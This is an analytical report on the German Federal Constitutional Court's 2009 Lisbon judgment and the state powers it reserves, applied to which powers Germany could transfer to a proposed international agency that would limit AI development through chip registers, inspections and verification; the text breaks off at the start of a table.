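# The German Lisbon judgment of 2009, the state functions it reserves, and an international AI agency

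## The case, the ruling and the constitutional terms

In the Lisbon judgment of 30 June 2009, the eight judges of the Second Senate of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether Germany could ratify the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union much of its present structure. They allowed Germany to complete ratification only after parliament had secured a stronger say over later changes to the EU's powers. They also set out how much authority Germany may hand to a body above the state and named five areas in which it may hand over little or nothing: criminal law, police and military force, the budget, social policy, and culture.

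The Court has published two English translations, which differ in wording. For example, the older one has "bridging clauses" where the newer one has "passerelle clauses". Quotations and paragraph numbers here follow the newer translation.

### What the treaty changed

The then 27 EU member states signed the Treaty of Lisbon on 13 December 2007. It kept most of the content of the earlier Constitutional Treaty, which French and Dutch voters had rejected in 2005, but dropped the word "constitution" and other terms normally used for states. The planned foreign minister, for instance, became a "High Representative".

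Before the Lisbon Treaty, the EU had three "pillars". The first, the European Community, was supranational: its institutions could make law that applied inside the member states and took precedence over conflicting national law. In the other two, foreign and security policy and police and criminal justice, governments cooperated and in principle had to agree unanimously. The treaty abolished the pillars and merged the Community into a single Union with its own legal personality. It moved police and criminal justice into the supranational part, including the power to set minimum rules for defining serious cross-border crimes. Foreign and security policy kept separate rules.

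Germany also stood to lose vetoes. Majority voting became the normal method in the Council, where ministers of the member governments vote on EU laws. Under the new formula, a majority generally needs 55% of the states, representing 65% of the Union's population. Several clauses also let the governments change the rules later without negotiating a new treaty. The passerelle clauses let them switch a subject from unanimity to majority voting. The flexibility clause let the Union pursue one of its objectives even where the treaties gave it no specific power to do so. But the treaty also gave every state an express right to leave, and gave national parliaments eight weeks to object that a draft EU law concerned something better left to the states.

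The Bundestag, the elected federal parliament, passed the act of approval (the statute by which parliament consents to a treaty) on 24 April 2008, with 515 of 574 votes. The Bundesrat, the chamber representing the governments of the sixteen federal states, or Länder, approved it on 23 May by a two-thirds majority. Both chambers also passed two accompanying laws. One amended the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949. The other, known in the judgment as the Strengthening Act, set out how the chambers would use their new rights in EU matters. Germany then had only to deposit its ratification document, but the Federal President announced that he would not certify it until the Court had decided.

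### Who sued, and how a voter could

Opponents of the treaty brought six sets of proceedings, which the Federal Constitutional Court heard together in February 2009. Two were disputes between organs of the state (*Organstreit*), in which a part of parliament can claim that another organ has infringed its rights. One member of the Bundestag brought one, and the parliamentary group of the left-wing party DIE LINKE brought the other. The remaining four were constitutional complaints, which individuals can file. They came from the same member, from a professor, from 53 members of the Bundestag, and from a group of four people.

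The disputes between organs failed. The Court dismissed the member's application as inadmissible. It heard DIE LINKE only on the argument that the treaty took away the Bundestag's decision over sending German troops abroad, and it rejected that argument. The group's broader claim, that parliament had given away too much democratic power, failed for lack of standing. The Court held in paragraph 206 that democracy is a principle of the constitution and not a right belonging to the Bundestag, so a group suing in the Bundestag's name could not sue over it, although voters could.

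The complainants relied on Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to elect the members of the Bundestag. A constitutional complaint requires a violation of the complainant's own rights. The Court held in paragraphs 174 and 175 that the right to vote covers more than casting a ballot, because citizens use elections to give parliament its authority and to steer how the state uses it. An election loses its meaning if parliament no longer has enough tasks and powers to act on that authority. A transfer of powers that leaves the Bundestag in this position therefore violates each voter's own right, even if everyone can still vote, and each voter may challenge it in court. The Court had already allowed such complaints in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the EU.

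Voters may use the same route to object that the EU lacks democratic legitimacy for the powers it receives, or that Germany is ceasing to be a sovereign state. But the Court refused to hear complaints about the rule of law and the separation of powers, because the complainants had shown no comparable link to democracy. The Court accepts complaints against an act of approval before the treaty is ratified, because ratification binds Germany under international law.

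The judgment cites Article 93 as the basis for constitutional complaints, but the Court's powers are now set out in Article 94, as the German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2024) explained in *It must not be possible for the rule of law in our country to be sabotaged from within*.

### The result

The Court upheld two of the three German laws. *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009), a Bundestag research note from the day after the ruling, records that the judges found the act of approval compatible with the Basic Law and had no objection to the constitutional amendment. The third law, the Strengthening Act, was partly unconstitutional because it gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat too small a part in EU lawmaking and treaty changes. Germany could not deposit its ratification until a law giving them adequate rights was in force. According to the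 Court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the judges were unanimous on the result and voted seven to one for the reasoning, which includes the limits on future transfers of powers.

The legal journal eucrim headed its summary *The Constitution Says Yes But to the Lisbon Treaty*. According to *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009* (2019), a comment in the German Law Journal, the act of approval is constitutional only as long as Germany observes the provisos in the Court's reasons. Paragraph 275 of the judgment supports this reading, since the judges there accept the EU's level of democratic legitimacy "provided that" Germany strengthens the procedural safeguards beyond what the treaties require. Parliament passed a replacement law, and the treaty came into force in 2009, as the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Rheinland-Pfalz (2016),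 a state body for civic education, notes.

The condition arose from a mismatch that the Federal Constitutional Court put at the centre of its press release. In some fields the Union had powers like those of a federal state, but its procedures for taking decisions and filling offices still followed the pattern of an international organisation, based on the equality of states. The judges thought the European Parliament could not make up for this because its voters do not count equally. Under the seat allocation then planned, a member elected in Malta would represent about 67,000 people and a member elected in Germany about 857,000. Most of the democratic legitimacy therefore had to come through national parliaments, which can provide it only if they keep enough matters to decide themselves.

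### The articles of the Basic Law

Article 20 contains the principles that Germany is a democratic and social federal state and that all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and other votes. Article 1 opens with "Human dignity shall be inviolable" (German Bundestag, 2022, *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, English edition).

Parliament can amend most of the constitution with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Article 79(3), the eternity clause, forbids amending some parts, including the principles of Articles 1 and 20 and the division of the country into Länder. The Federal Constitutional Court calls this protected core Germany's constitutional identity. The Court adds in paragraph 216 that the principle of democracy "is not subject to a balancing of interests", so a treaty's benefits cannot justify a transfer of powers that violates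 the core of democracy. Only the German people could go further, by adopting a new constitution, and the Court left open whether some limits would apply even then.

Two articles of the Basic Law allow Germany to transfer sovereign powers. Article 23 deals with the European Union. Its first paragraph, which the Bundestag reproduces in *Artikel 23 Grundgesetz*, commits Germany to helping develop the Union, provided that the Union respects democratic, social and federal principles, the rule of law and subsidiarity, and protects basic rights about as well as the Basic Law does. The Federation may transfer sovereign powers to the Union by a statute with the Bundesrat's consent. If a treaty change alters the content of the Basic Law, the two-thirds majority requirements and the eternity clause also apply.

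Article 24 covers other organisations. The Federation may transfer sovereign powers to them by statute (paragraph 1). It may also join a system of mutual collective security, such as the United Nations or NATO, and accept limits on its sovereignty for the sake of peace (paragraph 2).

Article 59(2) applies to treaties whether or not they transfer sovereign powers. A treaty that regulates the Federation's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation needs a federal statute. That statute is the ordinary act of approval, and it also gives the treaty effect in German law.

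The Basic Law allows Germany to join international bodies but limits the form and extent of its cooperation. In paragraph 220 the Court describes membership of the EU or the United Nations as a voluntary and mutual commitment that can widen a state's room for action. In paragraph 225 it holds that German state organs have no political discretion over whether to take part in European integration.

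### An association of sovereign states

The Basic Law permits the EU to be an association of sovereign states (*Staatenverbund*). In paragraph 229, the Federal Constitutional Court defines this as a close and lasting organisation of states that remain sovereign. The association exercises public authority on the basis of treaties, but the member states control its underlying order and their citizens supply its democratic legitimacy. The states stay "masters of the Treaties". The EU may be highly autonomous in daily politics, but the Court compares that autonomy to the self-government of a body that received its powers from someone else. Germany's entry into a European federal state would need a direct decision of the German people. A member state can leave the association, and the Court treats leaving as the end of a voluntary commitment rather than as secession.

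It follows that an international body has only the powers its member states have given it, a rule called the principle of conferral. The EU treaties contain this principle, but in paragraph 234 the Court also traces it to the member states' constitutions. On that view, other governments could not free Germany from the principle by rewriting the treaties.

The judges admit that the exact limits of conferred powers are hard to enforce. An act of approval can only outline a programme, and institutions develop a will of their own. They tend to read their mandates generously, inferring powers they need from powers they have. The court accepts this in paragraph 237 as part of conferring powers. In paragraph 238, it warns that if the powers are vague, or if the institutions can extend them on their own, the body is on the way to gaining the power to decide how far its own powers reach.

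German lawyers call that last power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. In paragraph 233, the Court forbids Germany to transfer it and requires each transfer of other powers to be limited in scope and, in principle, revocable. It rules out blanket authorisations in paragraph 236. Where a treaty clause might exceed these limits, the Court would rather read it narrowly or add a domestic safeguard than strike it down. For example, the judges read a Lisbon provision that has the Union provide itself with the means necessary to attain its objectives as a declaration of political intent that creates no power. Taken literally, the provision could let the Union raise whatever money it thinks it needs. The flexibility clause does have legal effect, so the judges required a German statute each time the Union wants to use it.

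### A treaty duty and a transfer of sovereign powers

These limits apply to transfers of sovereign powers, and most treaties transfer none. *Zum Begriff der Souveränität und zur Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten*, a paper by the Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2023), explains the term using a Court order of November 2022. In a transfer, Germany gives up its exclusive claim to rule within its own territory to the extent that law from another source can apply there directly, without a German body having to implement it or carry it out.

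Patents show the difference. If a treaty obliges Germany to protect a new kind of invention, parliament has to change the patent law, and until it does, an inventor cannot rely on the promised protection. If parliament never acts, Germany breaches the treaty, but German law stays the same. By contrast, the European Patent Organisation's office examines an application and grants a patent that can take effect in Germany without a decision by any German authority. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages name the organisation, along with the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, as a standard example of a transfer under Article 24(1).

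The same paper lists conditions that legal scholars and the Court attach to such transfers. Germany may transfer particular powers but never its public authority as a whole, and it must be a member of the organisation and have some say in it. One statute usually serves as both the act of approval under Article 59(2) and the act of transfer. According to the paper, a later decision of the Court seems more cautious about revocability than the Lisbon judgment. Under that decision, Germany cannot simply take back powers it has given to another subject of international law.

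An AI agency here means a proposed treaty body that would set, verify or enforce limits on AI development. It could rest on treaty duties alone or on transferred powers. The question is which powers Germany could transfer by an ordinary act of approval, which it could transfer only on strict conditions, and which it could not transfer at all. The judgment does not mention AI, so every answer is an inference from what the Court wrote about the European Union.

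## How the Court derived the five areas and how strictly each is protected

The judges derived the five reserved areas in paragraphs 244 to 260 of the judgment, starting from the right to vote. No article of the Basic Law lists them. The derivation shows why an area counts as sensitive and therefore how much power over it Germany can still transfer in any later treaty.

### From the vote to the list

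The German Federal Constitutional Court starts by requiring that European integration not erode democratic government in Germany and that the EU itself meet basic democratic standards. It derives the five areas from the first requirement.

In the Court's view, elections must give voters some influence over what the state does. Under paragraph 246, the Bundestag, and the government that depends on its support, must keep a formative influence on political developments in Germany. Germany meets this test if either the Bundestag keeps tasks and powers of substantial political weight or the federal government has decisive influence over how the EU takes its decisions. The second option suggests that a German veto inside an international body has some constitutional value, presumably because voters can hold the government to account for how it uses the veto.

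The Court's reasoning depends on the broad reading of the right to vote that allowed the complainants to bring their case. As the constitutional lawyer Dieter Grimm points out in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State* (2009), ratifying a treaty could hardly infringe the right to vote if that right only covered taking part in elections.

Next, in paragraph 247, the Court grants that sharing power between levels of government can give citizens more ways to take part and lets states deal with problems that no state can solve within its own territory. But when several levels decide together, voters cannot easily tell who made a decision, so they cannot hold anyone responsible for it. The Court concludes that democracy limits which powers Germany may transfer, and that these limits go further than the ban on giving up sovereign statehood, so Germany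 could transfer too much even while remaining a sovereign state.

In paragraphs 250 and 251, the Court then argues that democracy needs public debate as well as correct procedures. Citizens have to be able to follow the contest between government and opposition and know what the alternatives are. The judges accept that a European public is growing, but they think that people still see political issues and leaders largely through their own country's language, history and culture. Moving a decision to the EU therefore takes it away from where most people argue about politics. So the Court wants transfers of power to have foreseeable limits, above all in matters of personal development and social conditions, where transfers should go no further than cross-border coordination requires.

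In paragraph 249, before it has finished giving these reasons, the Court concludes that integration must leave the member states "sufficient political latitude" to shape economic, cultural and social conditions (the older translation has "sufficient space"). They need this latitude most for decisions that shape citizens' living conditions, especially their private freedom and their personal and social security, and for decisions that depend on shared cultural, historical and linguistic assumptions and that parties and parliaments debate in public.

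In its 1993 Maastricht judgment, the Court required the Bundestag to keep tasks of substantial weight but did not say which ones. Steinbach shows in *The Lisbon Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that other courts were just as vague. The French Constitutional Council referred to the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. The Czech Constitutional Court, ruling on the Lisbon Treaty in November 2008, left the limits mainly to the legislature because it considered them a political question. The German Court's attempt to name the powers was unprecedented, according to Steinbach.

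### The wider list and the five areas

The German Federal Constitutional Court gives two lists. The longer one, in paragraph 249, contains citizenship, military and non-military force, public revenue and spending including borrowing, and the conditions for serious interference with fundamental rights, such as imprisonment. It also contains cultural matters: language, family, education, religion, and the rules on freedom of expression, the press and assembly. The Court introduces these as examples, so the law professor Frank Schorkopf treats the list as non-exhaustive in *The European Union as An Association of Sovereign States*.

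Paragraph 252 lists the five areas: criminal law, police and military force, the budget, social policy, and culture. Unlike the longer list, it omits citizenship and the freedoms of expression and assembly, although paragraph 260 includes "parts of the media landscape" under culture. Social policy, which the longer list covers only indirectly, is now a separate area.

The two lists leave gaps. The Court never explains what it wants to protect in citizenship law, as Schönberger complains in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*. The gap on police powers is more serious. The Court names the police and the armed forces together in paragraph 252, but its detailed discussion in paragraphs 254 and 255 covers only the armed forces. It sets no separate test for the police, so only the general standard of paragraphs 249 and 251 applies to them.

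Neither list mentions the regulation of technology, trade or product safety, so a power over AI development seems to start outside the reserved areas. It would enter them if the AI agency used a reserved means, such as criminal punishment or armed force, or if its rules extended to a reserved subject, such as schools. This is an inference from the Court's silence, and it calls for caution because the examples in the longer list are not exhaustive.

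### What the wording allows in each area

Paragraph 248 is the main difficulty in reading the ruling. In it, the German Federal Constitutional Court holds that democracy does not in itself require the state to keep a predetermined amount or type of sovereign powers. It adds that Germany may join a political union whose joint powers extend into "the traditional core areas of the state's sphere of competence". Paragraph 249 begins with "However", and the first list follows.

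Schorkopf offers a partial explanation. The treaty's opponents argued that Germany was losing its statehood, as if a state had to hold a certain number of powers. At the hearing, the Bundestag's lawyers replied with studies that put the EU's share of German legislation lower than critics claimed. The judges asked which powers matter to the constitution's identity, because they did not want to decide the case by counting. Under this approach, a single important power can outweigh many minor ones.

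That explains the word "amount" but not "type". Paragraphs 253 to 260 explain the rest. There the Court reserves only certain decisions within each of the five areas for the state, and it protects some of them much more strictly than others.

The strictest wording concerns troops. The requirement that the Bundestag approve each deployment abroad is "beyond the reach of European integration", and EU law that overrode the Bundestag on a specific deployment would be "impermissible". Yet in the same paragraph the judges see no insurmountable obstacle to joint command centres, a common pool of forces or joint arms purchases. They allow harmonisation of criminal law for specific cross-border matters under narrowly defined conditions, provided that the member states generally keep substantial latitude. They accept that international obligations will cost money which the Bundestag cannot refuse to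 pay, but the Bundestag must keep overall responsibility for the budget, with enough room to choose what to raise and what to spend. Giving a supranational body substantial power over the type and amount of citizens' taxes and other levies would violate the principle of democracy.

This report uses three grades of protection, which are not the Court's own terms. A power is closed if Germany cannot transfer it, restricted if Germany can transfer it only on strict conditions, and open if an ordinary act of approval is enough to transfer it. The grades apply to individual powers, so one area can contain powers of different grades.

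| Area | What stays with Germany | What the Court allows | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law (paragraph 253) | In general, the choice of what to punish and how severely | Harmonisation for specific cross-border matters | Restricted |
| Police force (249, 252) | No separate test | No separate test; coordination that borders make necessary (251) | Restricted, by inference |
| Military force (254–255) | The decision on each deployment | Joint commands, pooled forces, joint procurement | Closed for deployment; at most restricted for the rest |
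| Budget (256) | Overall responsibility; substantial control of levies | Obligations that affect the budget | Closed for control of levies; open for ordinary costs |
| Social policy (257–259) | All fundamental decisions; the main responsibility for minimum living standards | Coordination, up to gradual approximation | Closed for fundamental decisions; restricted for the rest |
| Culture (260) | Primary responsibility for schools, family law, language and religion | No separate test; coordination that borders make necessary (251) | Restricted |

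The Court explains the "strict conditions" for transferring a restricted power only by saying that transfers should stay within what cross-border coordination requires. Steinbach objects that nobody can apply this as it stands, and he builds a usable test from the EU law principles of subsidiarity and proportionality. A transfer must remedy a disadvantage that comes from the cross-border character of the problem, and it must be necessary for that purpose, not merely useful. It must also be clear that states acting separately could not achieve the same result. Steinbach finds support in the Court's treatment of criminal law, where the political will of the EU institutions does not by itself prove a need for common rules.

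A restricted power should also be interpreted narrowly after it is transferred. Julio Baquero Cruz, a member of the European Commission's legal service writing in a personal capacity, draws this conclusion in his half of Auel and Baquero Cruz's *Karlsruhe's Europe*. He notes that the Court's formulas vary by area. The state must keep substantial room for action in one, overall responsibility in another and the essential decisions in a third. He concludes that the Union's role must remain secondary in all of them.

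A series of transfers, each acceptable alone, could also add up to a democratic deficit that the Basic Law would not tolerate. In paragraph 264, the judges give as one example of such a deficit a Union that exercises most of the legislative powers essential for democratic self-determination.

### Whether the list binds anyone

Grimm and Schorkopf both defend the judgment, but they disagree about the force of the list. Grimm finds the reasoning behind it "somewhat unclear". He observes that the Court neither bars the EU from legislating in these areas nor says what would happen if the EU did so intensively. He therefore treats the list as a warning that a treaty touching these areas puts the identity of the member states at risk and that the Court will examine it closely. He also counts the list among the judgment's many *obiter dicta*, remarks not needed to decide the case.

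The form of the judgment gives him some support. Where the German Federal Constitutional Court declares the Strengthening Act partly unconstitutional, the operative part refers to one section of the reasons, on the participation rights of the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The list of areas is in a different section. But the judges did apply the standard behind the list. They upheld the treaty partly because they found, after examining the new EU powers, that the Bundestag "retains tasks and powers of sufficient weight". Steinbach reports that in criminal law this examination led them to require a strict reading of the treaty and a particular justification each time the Union uses its powers.

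Schorkopf goes much further than Grimm. He writes that the sphere described in paragraph 249 belongs to the member states and "cannot be communitarized", meaning it cannot pass to the EU. Later in the article he says only that further integration in these fields will need detailed justification. The two statements are compatible only if the first is about the core of each field and the second is about the rest.

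The Court's wording supports a position between the two authors. Grimm is right about whole areas, since the Court closes none of them, but he understates the protection of certain decisions within them. The Court uses the language of prohibition when it applies the word "impermissible" to troop deployments and when it finds that a substantial transfer of power over levies would violate democracy. A German government can infer how the Court is likely to judge the next treaty even from remarks that did not decide the 2009 case.

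The EU treaty is a much weaker source for such a list. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Union to respect essential state functions, and Steinbach notes that it names territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. These overlap with police and military force, but for the budget, social policy and culture, the Court had to rely on its own reading of the Basic Law.

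### Two criteria behind the list

The Court never explicitly says how it chose the five areas. Steinbach, who worked at the German economics ministry when he wrote his article, finds two criteria in its reasoning.

One reason is cultural. Some decisions rest on values and traditions that differ between countries, so no common political community would support a European majority's decision on them. This reason covers family law, schools, language and religion, and Steinbach adds citizenship and criminal law. Criminal law fits because what a society punishes depends on what it finds intolerable.

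The other criterion comes from German public law. Under the essentiality principle (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*), parliament, not the administration, must take the decisions that fundamentally affect citizens' freedom and equality. Steinbach argues that the Court extended this domestic rule to Germany's relations with the EU. The principle explains why troop deployments, the budget and social policy are on the list. Criminal law, which met the first criterion, also meets this one because imprisonment is among the most severe things a state can do to a person.

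The essentiality principle does not quite support the argument on its own, because parliament does take an important decision when it passes an act of approval. The argument also depends on the link to elections. After a transfer, a new Bundestag majority can no longer decide the matter differently, so voters who want a change cannot get it through national elections.

Steinbach sees more trouble with the cultural criterion. He knows of no other national court of this rank that has used cultural difference to interpret democracy, and Belgium, Spain, Finland and Switzerland are democracies with several languages. It is also unclear who, other than judges relying on their own impressions, could determine when cultures have grown close enough. Scholars such as Joseph Weiler and Jürgen Habermas had argued that a political community can rest on shared constitutional values instead of a shared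 culture. Steinbach replies on the Court's behalf that common values do not produce a common debate. Europeans may all believe in human dignity and the rule of law without following the same election campaign. On this reading, culture only helps to explain why debate remains national.

This is a better argument than one from culture alone, but it depends on the lack of a European public debate, which can change. Steinbach considers whether transferring a power might create that debate, as may have happened with migration. He rejects this as undemocratic, because public opinion has to exist before it can legitimise a power. But debate can also grow for other reasons, and the Court concedes that it is growing. Schorkopf accordingly speaks of a theory of "(currently)" necessary state tasks. The eternity clause is permanent, but this argument for a restriction could weaken over time.

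Steinbach thinks the essentiality principle transfers more easily to other countries, because the main EU countries also require a parliamentary statute for intrusions on individual freedom. But its results differ even for the power that the German ruling most clearly bars from transfer, the power to send troops abroad. When he wrote, the French and Polish governments could do this without consulting parliament.

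### The objections

The harshest criticism comes from the law professors Halberstam and Möllers, in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*. They find no theory behind the list. German scholars once hoped to work out which tasks a state must perform, and the United States Supreme Court tried to define the traditional functions of the American states. Both gave up, and Halberstam and Möllers think the efforts failed because in an open democracy the voters decide what the state should do.

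They also dispute the Court's claim, in paragraph 252, that the five areas have "always" been crucial to democratic self-government. Many writers have described the welfare state as the beginning of the end of sovereignty, and religion was a subject of the Westphalian treaties, from which the modern idea of sovereignty comes. The Court also leaves out civil law, although the Civil Code was the central legal work of the new German nation state.

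The historical points are sound, and the Court's word "always" is hard to defend. But this does little to weaken the argument in paragraphs 246 to 251, which depends on what voters can decide now and where they debate it, not on history. That argument also helps explain why the Court includes family law, where tradition and belief weigh heavily. The Court gives no reason for leaving out the rest of civil law.

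Control of the currency is a classic power of the state, but it is missing from both lists. Bieber (2009), in *'An Association of Sovereign States'*, remarks that the list avoids any conflict with the existing division of powers between the EU and its members. Schönberger calls this political expediency, because Germany had already given up its currency and so the judges discreetly left it out. Halberstam and Möllers say the Court has recycled the "leftovers of European integration" as necessary elements of sovereignty. They suspect that it worked backwards from the one result it wanted, a stronger say for parliament over the passerelle clauses, and they claim that the five areas match the subjects of those clauses perfectly.

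Part of this criticism goes too far. The passerelle clauses that Halberstam and Möllers cite cover some environmental measures, which are on neither of the Court's lists, but not criminal law, schools or religion. The list also does not avoid every conflict with the EU, since the Lisbon Treaty was extending the EU's powers in criminal law and the judges complain in paragraph 260 that the EU is already encroaching on cultural matters. In paragraph 248 the Court reads Article 23 as permitting a monetary union, which explains why giving up the currency was lawful. That reading does not explain why a state needs control of its schools but not its own currency. The critics have the stronger argument here, and the list is much more convincing as an account of what German voters could still decide in 2009 than as a theory of what every state needs.

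If so, the Court may have frozen the division of powers as it stood that year, which is Schönberger's main worry. He asks why two-thirds majorities in both German chambers should be unable to transfer some powers over nationality or tax law if every member state agrees. Nobody can foresee when that might become necessary. He adds that the Basic Law's drafters wrote the eternity clause to stop a dictatorship from taking power under the appearance of legality, and that the Court had never used it to strike down a constitutional amendment.

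Grimm answers that the clause protects democracy against threats from any source. German law already forbids parliament to give away certain responsibilities, a lesson from the Enabling Act of 1933, by which the Reichstag handed its legislative power to Hitler's government. But Grimm is not certain that the clause forbids steps that would rebuild democratic principles at a higher level, and he thinks the Court should have said more about this. The grades of protection provide a second answer to Schönberger. He notes that on taxes the judges rule out only a substantial transfer, and he takes the vagueness as a sign that they lacked conviction. It could also be deliberate, because it leaves later parliaments free to transfer smaller powers. His objection applies fully only to the closed decisions.

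Baquero Cruz, in Auel and Baquero Cruz, suspects that the judges found the Maastricht judgment correct but too abstract to slow integration, and therefore tried to set limits that would last. He presents this as a guess and offers no direct evidence.

Grimm describes much the same purpose and approves of it. Federal constitutions usually divide powers by subject, but the EU treaties define many powers by a goal, the common market. Almost any national law can obstruct that goal, including rules on divorce, education, criminal punishment and the protection of monuments. The Commission and the European Court of Justice can therefore extend the Union's powers by interpretation, without a new treaty for parliaments to vote on. A list of subjects is a sensible response to powers defined by a goal. The same concern would probably arise with an AI agency whose mandate named only a goal, such as preventing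 dangerous AI, and left open which areas of national law it could reach.

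## What powers an international AI agency would have

No international body can yet limit AI development, so an AI agency's powers can only be inferred from proposals by researchers, companies and officials. Most of the detailed proposals would regulate AI through hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and inspectors can count them.

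Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six allow short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Fewer include stronger powers. Four would have an authority approve training runs in advance, four include a switch that disables chips, and two cap chip production. The paper assesses only whether the measures are technically feasible and leaves out the questions of law and sovereignty that the German ruling raises.

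### A 2023 proposal to certify states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization, modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, that would certify states, not companies. The organisation would set minimum safety standards. Each member state would write them into law, and its own regulator would supervise companies. The organisation would then check whether the state's oversight met the standards and grant or refuse a certificate.

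A state without a certificate would face trade restrictions. Other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve its AI, and could stop selling it specialised chips. Imposing these restrictions could be a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate.

Under this plan, no official of the organisation would have to enter a German data centre, though a state could choose to ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because states with leading AI companies worry that foreign inspectors would spread their secrets. They also exclude from the plan AI built for the military or the intelligence services, where they expect agreement to take longer.

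Germany would therefore accept duties but still make its own decisions. The threat of losing access to AI markets would put pressure on the Bundestag, but it would not give the organisation authority inside Germany.

### The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They describe the numbers in the draft as guesses and expect that in practice its contents would be divided among several treaties. Germany might then be able to join one and stay out of another.

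Under the draft, each state party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. But the parties are not equal. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an agreement between these two countries that others would join later. Unless the Council admitted Germany as a member, Germany could raise complaints, request inspections and recommend amendments, but could not vote on them. Amendments take effect for all parties once the Council's members agree. This is a weak position for a country whose constitutional lawyers expect it to have some say in any organisation to which it transfers sovereign powers.

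The draft measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³. These limits are low, because training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

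To enforce the limits, the draft also controls chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for a banned run. Each state has 120 days to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and file a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, which it must update at least every 90 days. Owners can keep their chips, but each transfer needs 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, even within one country.

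If a German company planned a training run between the two limits, the German government would first report it to the Technical Body, with all the code and training data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the site to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The run could not start until both countries' inspectors had approved it in writing. Afterwards the Technical Body could monitor the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. The inspectors' role is awkward under the German constitution because they act for two foreign states, while the constitution provides for transfers of powers to organisations.

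At declared facilities, the parties accept continuous checks on how the chips are used. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. If the Technical Body cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must power them off. The draft also covers military and intelligence data centres, although sensitive facilities may have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas.

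The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and the host state then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials from a treaty party may inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. The host state can reject individual inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

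When one party accuses another of a breach, the accused state has five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. It can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A state may take such action on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, normally after trying measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not need the Executive Council's prior consent, but the Council reviews whether each action was necessary and proportionate.

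A party can leave on 12 months' notice. It must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and other states may still use force if it later tries to build superintelligence. Germany could therefore regain its legal freedom by leaving, but it could not quickly regain the hardware it would need to use that freedom.

### How an agency would check compliance

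*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, leaves the choice of rules to states and examines how they could verify compliance. It covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which is a far narrower scope than covering clusters of more than 16 chips.

Verification has two parts. First, operators declare which models, data and code they used, and verifiers test whether the declarations are true and whether the models have the required properties. Second, verifiers have to establish that nobody did undeclared work in a known data centre or ran a hidden one. For known data centres, power meters and other sensors help verifiers estimate the total amount of computing done, and the declared work has to add up to that amount.

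Baker and colleagues propose six methods: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, external sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide substantial evidence on its own. Some chip features could also enforce rules by disabling hardware, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve disabling it. A treaty could also treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

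The technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the checks on and around the chips until research advances substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the required standard. *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, finds that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they installed special hardware and built a jointly verified data centre for confidential calculations.

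*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not yet available. An early treaty would therefore probably rely heavily on inspectors inside German buildings. Better devices could later reduce the number of visits, but some of them would also let an outside body switch off chips in Germany.

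### Eleven powers and their legal forms

A treaty can give an agency power in three legal forms. It can impose a duty on the state. It can provide for inspections that German authorities carry out or escort, using their own powers to enter the site. Or it can let the agency make decisions that bind companies directly, as with European patents.

The third form transfers sovereign powers and the first does not. Inspections fall between them. They would probably count as a transfer if foreign inspectors could force their way in without a German official. These classifications are inferences from German law, since the proposals do not address it.

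| Power | What it involves | Main source | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | The state reports where chips are | Scher and colleagues | Duty on the state |
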